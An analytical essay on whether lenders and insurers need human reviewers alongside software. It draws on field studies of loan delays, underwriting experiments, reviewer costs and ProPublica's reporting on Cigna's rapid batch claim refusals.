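Speed and ease were the most commonly chosen benefit, at 58%. The most common concern, at 59%, was that AI would be less able than bank staff to take account of individual circumstances. Respondents also worried that bank staff would rely on AI too heavily instead of using their own judgment (57%) and that it would be hard to understand how the lender reached its decision (54%). Respondents could choose as many items as they liked. Since 58% and 59% add up to 117%, at least 17% must have chosen both the speed benefit and the concern about individual circumstances.

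Respondents thought the benefits of AI in lending slightly outweighed the concerns, which counts in favor of automation. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need a small loan urgently, were less positive about most of the uses of AI in the survey. Respondents were warier of AI in general. 63% were uncomfortable with it making decisions that affect their lives, and 65% would be more comfortable if they could appeal.

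The survey doesn't show how long a lender's customers would wait for a person's decision. It combined "faster" and "easier" in one item, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to get either. Only 24% had heard of AI being used for loans. A lender could test its customers' willingness to wait by offering applicants a choice between an answer from software now and an answer from a loan officer by five o'clock, then counting how many choose each.

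### A ten-hour delay in Mexico

Waiting can also change what happens after a loan is approved. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied 11,512 loans that an online lender in Mexico made to 7,206 people between November 2018 and May 2019. The loans were for about $75 to $150, lasted seven to 30 days, and carried annual rates of up to 478.8%. Borrowers defaulted on more than a quarter of them.

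The lender told people they could get a loan in "minutes". It approved them within a single online session, but first-time borrowers then waited an average of 24 hours for the money, and repeat borrowers waited nine hours. An employee had to phone first-time borrowers to verify their identity. Every approved loan then went into a spreadsheet, and two to four times a day an employee sent a batch to the bank, which paid out the loans in each batch together.

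These batches created a natural experiment. A borrower who applied just in time for one batch got the money sooner than a similar borrower who applied slightly later and had to wait for the next. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, and the lender sent them at different times each day, so borrowers couldn't time their applications to catch an early one. Burlando and colleagues compared loans on either side of each cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity.

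The researchers could not see exactly when each batch closed to new applications, so they used the last application that made it in as a marker. Some applications just after that marker had arrived in time but taken unusually long to process, often for reasons connected with weaker credit. The researchers therefore left out the marker itself and everything from the next 20 minutes. They argue that any remaining bias would make the effect of waiting look smaller than it was.

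Missing a batch added about 9.8 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it, and raised the share of borrowers who repaid by 5.6 percentage points. Since 26.7% of all loans in the sample went unpaid, that is a 21% reduction in defaults. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about one and ten points. The result was clearer for repeat borrowers, at 7.4 points, than for first-time borrowers, whose 5.4-point increase could be due to chance.

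Across all the loans, borrowers who waited longer were slightly less likely to repay, so a lender that looked only at its own records would have reached the opposite conclusion. This can happen because a mistake on the form, for example, can both slow down an application and be a sign that the borrower will struggle. Firms that defend instant decisions by saying that their fastest loans perform best may be mistaking this correlation for an effect of speed.

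#### Why borrowers repaid more often

The delay didn't work by driving bad borrowers away. Only about 2.5% of borrowers cancelled before the money arrived, which required contacting customer service, and those who missed a batch were no more likely to cancel. Repayments in the first week were also the same in both groups, so the delayed borrowers weren't sending the money straight back. Repayments began to differ from about the seventeenth day.

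Burlando and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people used the money differently. A borrower may have reconsidered a purchase or a bet after a night's sleep, or a spouse may have found out about the loan and had a say in how to spend it. The effect was large for married borrowers and close to zero for unmarried ones. It was also large when the delay ran overnight and absent when the money still came the same day, although this difference was less certain.

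The researchers had no data on what borrowers bought, so this is an inference from a few subgroups. They could not exclude two other explanations. The opportunity to spend the money, such as a football match to bet on, may have passed before the money arrived. Or borrowers may have taken a second loan elsewhere, which would have helped them repay the first but left them deeper in debt. The effect was much larger among borrowers with better credit scores, who could more easily have borrowed elsewhere.

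It is therefore unclear whether the delay made borrowers better off. Those who avoided default kept a better credit record and could borrow again. But some borrowers may have needed the money that evening for medicine, and the study can't identify them.

#### What the delay was worth to the lender

The lender's gain is easier to estimate. Suppose it lends $100 and charges $30, and borrowers who default pay nothing. If 73.3% repay, the lender gets back an average of $95.29 per loan and loses money. If 78.9% repay, it gets back $102.57 and makes a small profit before its other costs. The delay therefore earns the lender an extra $7.28 per loan, or about 74 cents for each hour of waiting.

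The benefit would be smaller where fewer people default. Burlando and colleagues cite studies of digital loans in Kenya and Nigeria with default rates of 7%. A 21% reduction from that level would raise repayment by 1.5 points, worth about $1.90 on the same loan. A lender with very few defaults would gain almost nothing, and losing even a few customers could cancel that gain.

The Mexican lender didn't appear to lose customers. Borrowers who missed a batch were, if anything, more likely to borrow again, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But they had already been approved and didn't know that others were getting paid sooner. A lender that advertised a ten-hour wait might lose people before they applied. Burlando and colleagues, who had talked to people in the industry, thought borrowers very likely care about speed to some degree.

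The delay came after approval, so the loans spent the extra ten hours in a queue and nobody reconsidered them. The study therefore measures how waiting affected borrowers and provides no evidence that a person makes better lending decisions than software. The lender could have had the same benefit by approving loans in one second and paying them out the next morning. A law requiring such a pause would protect a cautious lender from faster rivals.

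The study weakens the claim that a lender can't spare the time for human review. This lender lost nothing by waiting, so it would have needed another reason to leave out a reviewer, such as the reviewer's wages or a belief that the reviewer would add little.

### Fraud under fast approval

A pause can also give a firm time to catch fraud. The largest examples of fraud without such a pause come from the pandemic, when governments set the speed. In May 2020 the British government launched the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which offered small businesses up to £50,000. Applicants declared their own turnover, banks did not have to check whether applicants could afford the loan, and many businesses had the money within days. The scheme lent about £47 billion. In December 2021 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported a government estimate that £4.9 billion of it had gone to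 fraud. Later estimates were lower.

The inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion of pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the total, had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants. The agency itself put likely fraud at about $36 billion.

Both governments had a good reason to hurry, because businesses that had closed under lockdown still owed wages and rent. The absence of human reviewers also does not explain all of this fraud. British banks at first had no shared way to check whether a business had already taken a loan from another bank. They got one about a month after the launch, when they had already paid out more than half the money. Software can run that check in seconds, so delaying the launch would have been more useful than delaying each application.

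The danger is also smaller for an ordinary lender than it was in the pandemic schemes. The British government guaranteed those loans in full, so banks had little to lose from a fraudulent application that met the rules. A lender that risks its own money has a stronger reason to slow down when something looks wrong.

Insurers risk their own money, and they face a newer kind of fraud. Anyone can use an image generator to add a dent to a photo of a car or produce a plausible garage bill. In 2024 the British arm of the insurer Allianz reported that cases involving manipulated photos, videos and documents had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The problem could still be small if there were few cases to begin with, and insurers can count only the fakes they catch.

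Waiting helps expose a fake picture only if the insurer uses the time, for example to ask for another photo from a different angle, ring the garage or search earlier claims for the same image. Only some of these checks need a person, and a person who just glances at the photo may do no better than the software.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims of $300 each, and 1% are fake. If it pays them all instantly, it loses $30,000 to fraud. If holding every claim for a day lets it catch half of the fakes, it saves $15,000, or $1.50 per claim, before paying for the checks. If each policyholder who leaves costs $100 in future profit, the delay stops being worthwhile once it drives away 150 people, or 1.5% of claimants. If the insurer can catch the same fakes by holding only the 500 most suspicious claims, it can pay the other 9,500 at once, which should drive away fewer customers.

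## What a human reviewer adds to the decision

Time for a review is worth having only if the reviewer improves the decision. In the Mexican study, waiting helped even though nobody looked at the loans again. A reviewer may correct some of the software's mistakes but may also make some correct decisions wrong. The error gap is the software's error rate minus the error rate when a person also reviews the case, so it is positive if review helps and negative if it does harm.

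### Estimating the error gap

A lender can err by approving someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for $500 loans. The lender could use its software alone, add a careful reviewer, or add a timid reviewer who refuses anybody doubtful:

| Who decides | Approved but defaulted | Refused but would have repaid | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 60 | 40 | 10% |
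| Software and a careful reviewer | 50 | 30 | 8% |
| Software and a timid reviewer | 30 | 120 | 15% |

The error gap is two percentage points with the careful reviewer and minus five with the timid one. The lender might still prefer the timid one. If it loses $400 on each default and $40 of profit on each good customer it turns away, its errors cost $25,600 with software alone, $21,200 with the careful reviewer and $16,800 with the timid one. The timid reviewer turns away 120 people who would have repaid, and the harm to them doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

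An experiment is the most reliable way to estimate the gap. The lender picks half of its applications at random and lets the software decide them alone. A reviewer also looks at the other half, with as much time and information as reviewers normally get. The lender then waits for the loans to fall due, which can take weeks for a small loan and years for a car loan. With error rates like the first two in the table, the lender would need about 3,200 applications in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap. A few memorable cases in which a loan officer spotted something are much weaker evidence.

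### Errors that lenders rarely see

Lenders rarely know how many good customers they refuse, because they can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. A lender that counts only defaults would therefore rate overly cautious reviewers and overly strict software too highly.

Leaving refused applicants out of the test data also makes software look more accurate than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that trains its scoring model on the people it has already accepted. When they tested the model on other accepted borrowers, about 1.4% of the loans it would approve seemed to be bad. On a representative set of applicants, the figure was 21%. The first figure was lower because earlier rounds of lending had already removed most of the risky people from the test.

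The problem was smaller at Monedo, a real online lender that had approved some applicants at random. The usual method, which tests only on approved applicants, misjudged the share of bad loans by about 3.6 percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 1.3 points by also including refused applicants, with estimates of how likely each was to repay.

A lender can test directly whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid by approving a few of them at random. If it refuses 5,000 applicants a month, it could approve 50 of them for $500 loans, and defaults would cost it at most $25,000.

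Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did something similar with a South African lender that turned away half of its first-time applicants. A scoring model made a recommendation, but branch staff made the final decision, and senior managers suspected them of being too strict. Loan officers sorted the people they had refused into hopeless and marginal cases. A computer then randomly picked some of the marginal cases for them to approve. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*.

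The extra loans seem to have made money, though much less than the lender's ordinary ones. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had picked for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, although they also reported more stress and depression. The loans helped even though they cost 200% a year. In this case people, as well as a score, had been making the invisible errors. The officers followed only 53% of the instructions to approve, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk.

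Insurers can check their refusals more easily than lenders can. A lender that refuses a loan can't observe whether the borrower would have repaid it, but an insurer can reopen a random sample of refused claims and have an experienced adjuster investigate whether, for example, a burst pipe caused the damage. None of the studies that follow looked at insurance, so their results may not carry over to claims.

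### Software in place of an underwriter

The most direct comparison of software with people comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) examines one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and randomly assigned half to the software and half to its underwriters. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

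The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. Some of the extra profit came from the software's interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points higher. But higher rates normally make default more likely, so the lower default rate suggests that the software was also better at judging risk.

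Underwriters did worst where they had a reason to bend the rules. A car dealer typically sends a buyer's application to several lenders, which compete for it. This lender required an exception and a higher rate if the loan was more than 125% of the car's value, for example more than $25,000 on a $20,000 car. To win the business, an underwriter could offer a risky buyer a competitive rate on a loan just under the limit. Jansen and colleagues found that the underwriters' loans just below 125% went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans and were 27.9% more profitable.

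The software's advantage over the underwriters also varied by borrower. Its profit was 4.1 points higher than theirs among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points higher among the quarter with the highest. The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes the two as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, which are also the loans where a lender has the least reason to pay an underwriter.

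The experiment measured profit and default only on loans that went ahead, about 7% of the applications, so it can't show whether software or people wrongly refused more applicants. It also replaced the underwriter with software, so it doesn't measure the error gap, which depends on what a person adds when reviewing the software's decision.

#### When the pandemic changed the economy

The car-loan experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. A scoring model learns from past borrowers, so it may fail when conditions change and new borrowers stop resembling old ones. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail* with about 180,000 loans that the US finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen made between 2018 and 2022.

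These lenders didn't assign applications at random, so Khoei compared loans on either side of certain credit scores. Applicants just above these cutoffs were more likely to get an automatic decision than those just below. At Nissan, for example, passing a score of 720 raised the chance by 16 percentage points. Burlando and colleagues made a similar comparison with the batches in Mexico.

Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans near these cutoffs defaulted at similar rates. Khoei estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

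The second figure is surprisingly large, given that only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Khoei's method divides the change in defaults at the cutoff by the change in automation there. The relevant change in automation was only about 5.5 points, so a rise in defaults of roughly 0.8 points produces an estimate of 14.3. The study is therefore stronger evidence that underwriters did better in the pandemic than of how much better they did.

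Khoei also compared whole lenders. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 points relative to lenders that used both software and people. This is a more plausible estimate of the effect on ordinary loans, but the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways.

The underwriters seem to have done better by being more cautious. They approved smaller and shorter loans, while the software's loans changed little. Khoei infers from the loan terms that the underwriters realized government relief had inflated people's credit scores and that workers in some industries were about to lose their jobs, but the data didn't record what they were thinking. The difference later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

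Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved work back to people when the pandemic hit, but the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Existing staff were busy, and new underwriters take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had nobody to move the work to. A lender that removes its underwriters because they add little in a normal year may be unable to get them back in a crisis.

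### A person checking the software

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still reduce its errors by correcting more bad decisions than the good ones they overturn. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and the reviewer would get 150 wrong working alone. If the reviewer checks the software's decisions, corrects 30 mistakes and overturns ten good decisions, the number of errors falls to 80. If the reviewer instead overturns 40 good decisions while correcting the same 30 mistakes, it rises to 110.

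*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators judged loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone, although the size of the improvement differed between the four conditions.

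Lu explained in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. The algorithm was already very accurate, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made the decisions worse. Seeing its reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but helped them choose better cases to dispute. They did best when the reasons seemed to contradict one another, for example if the algorithm rated someone a low risk while giving weight to three recent missed payments. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans, so both applicants and the lender gained in this experiment.

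In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-information company and 428 of its clients, suppliers that let other businesses buy goods now and pay later. The company's software recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, also got a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew about the customer. The rest saw only the recommendation.

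Suppliers with the slider departed further from the software's recommendations, and their customers later paid more reliably. But all of the improvement came from private firms without public accounts or a social media presence. For private firms that were on social media, the slider made no measurable difference. Costello and colleagues think the software had learned to use that kind of public information, taking over part of what people used to contribute.

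The slider increased risk among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Those suppliers also received more orders afterwards, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately. The software was designed only to predict late payment, but a sales manager also cares about next year's orders. Such a decision would look like a mistake in a study that counts only late payments.

The experiment was short, and it compared more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider could still ignore the software. Trade credit also differs from a personal loan, since a supplier may know the customer from years of dealings. An online lender usually lacks that knowledge of a new applicant unless someone takes the time to talk to them.

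*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) found a benefit from human review even when reviewers had the same information as the software. LendingClub, a US online lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewed borrowers received higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles, and the increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rates predicted. Woo and colleagues add that reviewers may have been too cautious, perhaps to protect themselves from blame, which would mean that some reliable borrowers paid more because of the review.

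#### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers made the lending decisions at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, from 2016 to 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the software has recommended a decision and a loan officer has made the final one after an online interview of about 30 minutes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved under this arrangement in 2024.

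The officers lent more than the software recommended, for longer and at lower rates. The average loan was 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, against a recommendation of 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average profit on a loan was 13,153 yuan, and would have been 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the software. As a share of the money lent, the officers added 0.209% on average, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

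Officers added more to the decision when they had learned something that couldn't easily be fed into the software, such as whether the borrower's family would help in a bad month or why a lawsuit appeared on the record. They added less when the borrower came from their own hometown, when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, and when they were probably tired. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. After that, officers made better use of what they learned in interviews, and the pressure to approve did less harm. But the effects of tiredness and of distrusting the software got worse.

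The estimate of the average benefit is weak because nobody knows how the loans would have turned out on the software's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that the same borrowers would have defaulted either way. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that an officer who lends too much may cause the default. The estimate would then count a default against the software that the software's terms might have prevented. The objection is serious because the officers lent over a quarter more than the software advised.

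Liu also points out that the study includes only approved loans. Chinese privacy rules bar the lender from keeping information about people it refused, so nobody can count the good borrowers whom officers turned away. The study gives useful evidence about when officers help, but the 0.209% figure is too uncertain to justify either hiring or dismissing them.

### Which cases suit people

The car-loan underwriters struggled with complex cases, while the suppliers with sliders did best with firms that were hard to assess. These results are compatible because cases can be hard for different reasons. A borrower with five debts, an irregular income and an old bankruptcy has a long record that is hard to weigh, which software is good at doing. A new business with no published accounts has almost no record, and a person can help by finding out more. The Chinese officers fit this pattern, since they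 added less when a borrower had loans from other lenders and more when they gathered new facts in the interview.

The pandemic also made cases hard to judge, because lenders had plenty of data but it described an economy that no longer existed. A reviewer who read the news could know that hotels were closing before any hotel worker had missed a payment. This advantage is temporary, because the defaults eventually become part of the data.

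Incentives explain much of the rest. Car-loan underwriters wanted to win business and were too generous near the cutoff, while the South African loan officers had reason to fear defaults and were too strict. Software has a real advantage here because bonuses don't influence its decisions. But if a firm rewards its reviewers for speed or volume and they make poor decisions, the pay scheme may be at fault. The firm should try a better one before concluding that people have nothing to add.

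Reviewers also need to stay alert, and accurate software can make that harder. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people make less effort as the software improves, so a team with better software can make worse decisions. The experiment had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés, so the result may not apply to loan officers. Still, it is easy to imagine a reviewer who has agreed with the last 50 recommendations being tempted to check the next one less carefully.

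Most of the ways people improved decisions take time. Ten seconds isn't enough to interview a business owner, and probably isn't enough to notice that two of the software's reasons conflict. So a firm that gives reviewers ten seconds and finds they add nothing has tested only nominal review.

The software in these studies worked from data it had not collected itself. Current AI models can talk with applicants and read the documents they send, so software might now gather some of the facts that gave the Chinese officers their advantage. None of these experiments tested that. If it works, the error gap will shrink for applicants with thin records, and lenders will have to measure it again.

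### Reasons for a person besides accuracy

A person can be useful to a customer without making the decision more accurate. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained software on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the software's risk assessment.

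The bankers changed some of the software's advice but didn't measurably improve it. Their final recommendations were three points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 270 recommendations. The bankers took about ten minutes to review all ten loans, and longer reviews might have given a different result.

The researchers then gave bank customers money to invest and randomly assigned them to advice from the software or from a banker working with it. Customers followed the banker's advice more closely, especially on riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Both sources were right on seven of the ten loans, so the banker's recommendations were no better. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting advice when a human was involved.

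That benefit depended on the advice being good. Customers would presumably have followed a banker's bad advice more closely too, and lost money. The benefit also depended on customers being free to ignore the advice, and a loan applicant can't ignore a refusal. The study supports having a person explain a decision to a customer, but it's weak evidence for having a person make the decision.

An applicant may also want a chance to explain their circumstances to a person. If they missed three payments because they spent a month in hospital, knowing this could make the lender's forecast more accurate. But some applicants would want to explain even if the decision stayed the same. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, the most common concern about AI in lending was that it would take less account of individual circumstances, which may partly reflect this wish. The chance to explain matters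 much less to applicants the software has approved.

A lender can also choose to be kind to a borrower in hardship even when the software's forecast is right. If a borrower who has lost a job asks to skip two payments, a manager may agree although the software correctly predicts that this will cost the lender $60. That decision would count as an error in an experiment that measured only profit, so such an experiment can't show whether lenders should allow it. But human involvement doesn't guarantee kindness. At the Chinese lender, an employee first tries to negotiate a new schedule with a borrower who falls behind, but debt collectors may later contact the borrower's relatives to shame them into paying.

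People also want somebody to be accountable for a decision and able to explain and correct it. This doesn't always require a reviewer for every case, since a manager can take responsibility for what the software does across thousands of loans. A reviewer who signs 400 decisions a day can't really answer for any of them, even if the firm can blame that person when one is wrong. Lu argues in the ASU News interview that banks should decide who has authority to overrule an algorithm and check how those overrides affect approvals and refusals.

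### Whether accuracy or speed is the reason

If software makes fewer errors alone than with a reviewer, a lender that cares only about accuracy should leave the reviewer out, even if the applicant would happily wait a week. Promising a decision in ten seconds may please customers, but it doesn't strengthen that argument. The car lender in the random experiment had a good reason, unrelated to any deadline, to prefer its software to its underwriters.

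If a reviewer would reduce errors, a firm that skips review to answer sooner will give some applicants loans they can't repay and refuse others loans they could have repaid. That can still be the right choice if waiting would do more harm than the errors, and a later section gives a rule for comparing the two. To defend the choice, the firm has to compare the software alone with the software plus a reviewer on the kind of case in question. Showing that the software is accurate in general isn't enough.

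When human review barely changes the error rate, even a small disadvantage to waiting can justify instant approval. This may be true of many small loans to people with long, clean credit records, where the case for instant approval is strongest. The case is weaker for people with little credit history, and for almost everyone when the economy suddenly changes.

Firms often say that their software is both faster and better than human reviewers. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence. If a firm wouldn't bring reviewers back even if its customers were content to wait until tomorrow, the deadline isn't its real reason for removing them. It should then produce its error rates, including an estimate of its errors among the people it refuses, or admit that it is saving money. If it would bring them back, it believes that reviewers improve its decisions, and it should be able to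 say roughly how much accuracy it is giving up for speed.

The Chinese lender already had software that could decide on loans alone, and competition for borrowers was increasing. It still added a half-hour interview because it wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses and expected its officers to learn things about them that the software would miss.

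## Telling a time limit from a saving on staff

We can test whether a deadline is a firm's real reason for leaving out human review by asking whether the firm would use a reviewer if the customer were happy to wait a day. If it wouldn't, it probably thinks reviewers cost too much or add too little.

To separate cost from accuracy, we can ask whether a firm would use reviewers if they also worked for free. If it would, it is leaving them out to save on staff. If not, it presumably thinks its software decides better alone.

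How a firm treats cases that already wait is better evidence than its answers to hypothetical questions, because it can answer those however it likes. The Mexican lender kept approved loans in a spreadsheet for hours, and nobody used the time to reconsider them. If a file sits in a queue for two days and no one opens it, lack of time isn't the reason a person didn't review it.

A firm's internal case for automation can also reveal its motive. If managers estimated how many underwriters they could cut but not how many applicants would give up after waiting an hour, they were probably trying to save on wages.

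### The cost of reviewing unclear cases

A lender has to pay for the staff time that human review takes. Suppose it gets 10,000 applications a day and its software can settle 92% of them with confidence. The other 800 are unclear. If a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each, the lender needs 160 reviewer-hours a day. That is about 25 people, if each spends six and a half hours of a shift on reviews.

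Suppose also that an hour of reviewing costs the lender $40, including breaks, training and supervision. The daily bill is $6,400, which is $8 per review. Spread over all 10,000 applications, it is 64 cents each:

cost per application = share reviewed × hours per review × cost per hour = 0.08 × 0.2 × $40 = $0.64

The hourly cost is an assumption, and a lender can substitute its own figure. The share of unclear cases matters just as much. If it doubles to 16%, perhaps because a change in the economy has made the software's predictions less certain, the cost doubles to $1.28.

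Reviewing every application would take 2,000 hours and cost $80,000 a day. If a fifth of applicants take a loan and each loan earns $40, the lender also earns $80,000 a day, so full review would use up everything it makes. Reviewing only the unclear cases would use up 8%. A lender may well be right that it can't afford to have a person review every small loan, but it may still be able to afford to have a person review some.

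Better decisions should recover some of the $6,400. At $8 per review, a reviewer who prevents one $400 default in every 50 cases covers the cost. The careful reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants saved the lender $4.40 per case, less than the $8 needed. But that reviewer looked at everyone, including people the software had judged easily, and a reviewer who sees only unclear cases may find more mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant.

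### What a 30-minute promise adds

The 160 hours are enough only if the lender can spread the work evenly. A lender that promises an answer by the next day can leave applications that arrive at 9 p.m. for the morning shift, but one that promises an answer within 30 minutes needs reviewers on duty whenever people apply.

Suppose people apply between 8 a.m. and midnight, and 40% of the unclear applications arrive between 6 and 10 p.m., when people are home from work. During those four hours, 80 arrive each hour, enough to keep 16 reviewers busy. During the other 12 hours, 40 arrive each hour, enough for eight.

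Applications don't arrive at regular intervals, though, so a lender with exactly 16 reviewers in the evening would soon have a long queue. A 12-minute review leaves 18 minutes for waiting. By a standard queueing formula, two spare reviewers at all times are enough for about 97% of cases to reach a reviewer within those 18 minutes. The lender therefore needs 18 people at the peak and ten at other times, which adds up to 192 hours. If it also pays 25% more after 6 p.m., the costs are:

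| | Answer by the next day | Answer within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours a day | 160 | 192 |
| Cost a day | $6,400 | $8,600 |
| Cost per review | $8.00 | $10.75 |
| Cost per application | $0.64 | $0.86 |

The faster promise adds 22 cents per application, about a third, to the 64 cents that review costs at any speed. A lender that would pay 64 cents but not 86 is leaving out the reviewer because of the deadline. If it wouldn't pay even 64 cents, the reason is wages, and it would still leave out the reviewer if customers were willing to wait longer.

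A small lender can more plausibly say it is short of time. With 100 applications a day, it gets eight unclear ones, which take 1.6 hours in total to review. To answer them within 30 minutes, it has to keep somebody available for 16 hours a day. At the same rates, that costs $700 a day, or $7 per application, unless the person can do other work between cases. With a next-day promise, the cost falls to 64 cents per application.

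Hiring more reviewers would not let a lender review an application in ten seconds, because each review takes 12 minutes. But the lender could answer 9,200 applicants in ten seconds, refer the 800 unclear cases to a reviewer, and tell those applicants that a person will reply within half an hour. If a lender says ten seconds leaves no time for review, that is because it chose to promise a ten-second answer in unclear cases too.

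### How much an insurer can save

In insurance, for example, Lemonade's cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 to $14, a reduction of 68%. For the dog owner who receives $160, the handling cost would have fallen from 27.5% of the payment to just under 9%. On a million such claims, the insurer would save $30 million.

A fall in handling costs per claim may not come entirely from replacing people. Costs can also fall because a company has grown or receives a larger share of simple claims.

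An insurer can save on staff by automating claims without paying them instantly. Software that reads an invoice at noon and releases the money at midnight costs about as much to run as software that pays in three seconds. An insurer could therefore automate only to save money, then advertise the speed that came with it. Customers couldn't tell from the advertisement whether the insurer had automated for speed or to save money.

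### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented dispute over time and staff cost concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

An insurer can refuse to pay for a test that it considers medically unnecessary, but many US states require a doctor to review the claim first. Typically, staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it, and a doctor employed by the insurer reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal this way could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, paying the bill often cost less.

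For its PxDx system, Cigna drew up a list of tests and the diagnoses that justified each one. If a doctor billed for a test with a diagnosis that wasn't listed for it, the software marked the claim for refusal. According to former employees, medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

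ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for roughly 75 full-time doctors. If a doctor's hour costs $150, Cigna spent about $15,000 on the signatures and would have spent $3.75 million on five-minute reviews, or $12.50 per claim.

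One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the same two months. At the average speed, that is about 40 hours of work. If the reported figures are right, the director reviewed the claims in name only.

#### Whether a deadline required it

No deadline seems to have required this speed. The patients had already had their tests, so nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Federal rules give employer health plans 30 days to refuse a claim for care already received. ProPublica doesn't describe any promise by Cigna to decide within seconds, and few people would want a faster refusal if a slower review might lead to payment.

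Doctors benefit from fast payment, which was Cigna's main explanation. Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". Speed is a good reason to let software approve claims whose codes match. It doesn't explain why a doctor would spend only 1.2 seconds on a claim whose codes don't match, because reviewing those claims for longer wouldn't delay the approvals.

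One possible advantage of a quick refusal is that a patient's doctor who simply entered the wrong code can correct it and get paid sooner. Taking an extra day to refuse would lose little of that benefit.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of PxDx, gave a different reason from the company's. He told ProPublica that having doctors review each refusal manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors. "That adds administrative expense to medicine," he said. His argument is about staffing and would be just as strong if every patient were willing to wait a month.

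In 2014, Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had previously paid for all such tests without review. In an internal presentation, officials estimated that the change would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

The expected saving was about $135 per refused claim. If an ordinary refusal cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost $65 on each of these claims it refused that way. Cheap refusals therefore made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid, as well as saving doctors' time on decisions it was already making.

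Appeals could correct some mistakes, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that his own doctor had ordered because of his bone pain. The test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no previous deficiency. About seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. His case alone can't show how often PxDx was wrong, but it shows that a reviewer could find grounds for a refused test by reading the patient's record.

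#### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes much of this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for about 50 relatively low-cost tests and treatments. The company said the software only matches codes and is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna also said that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for it.

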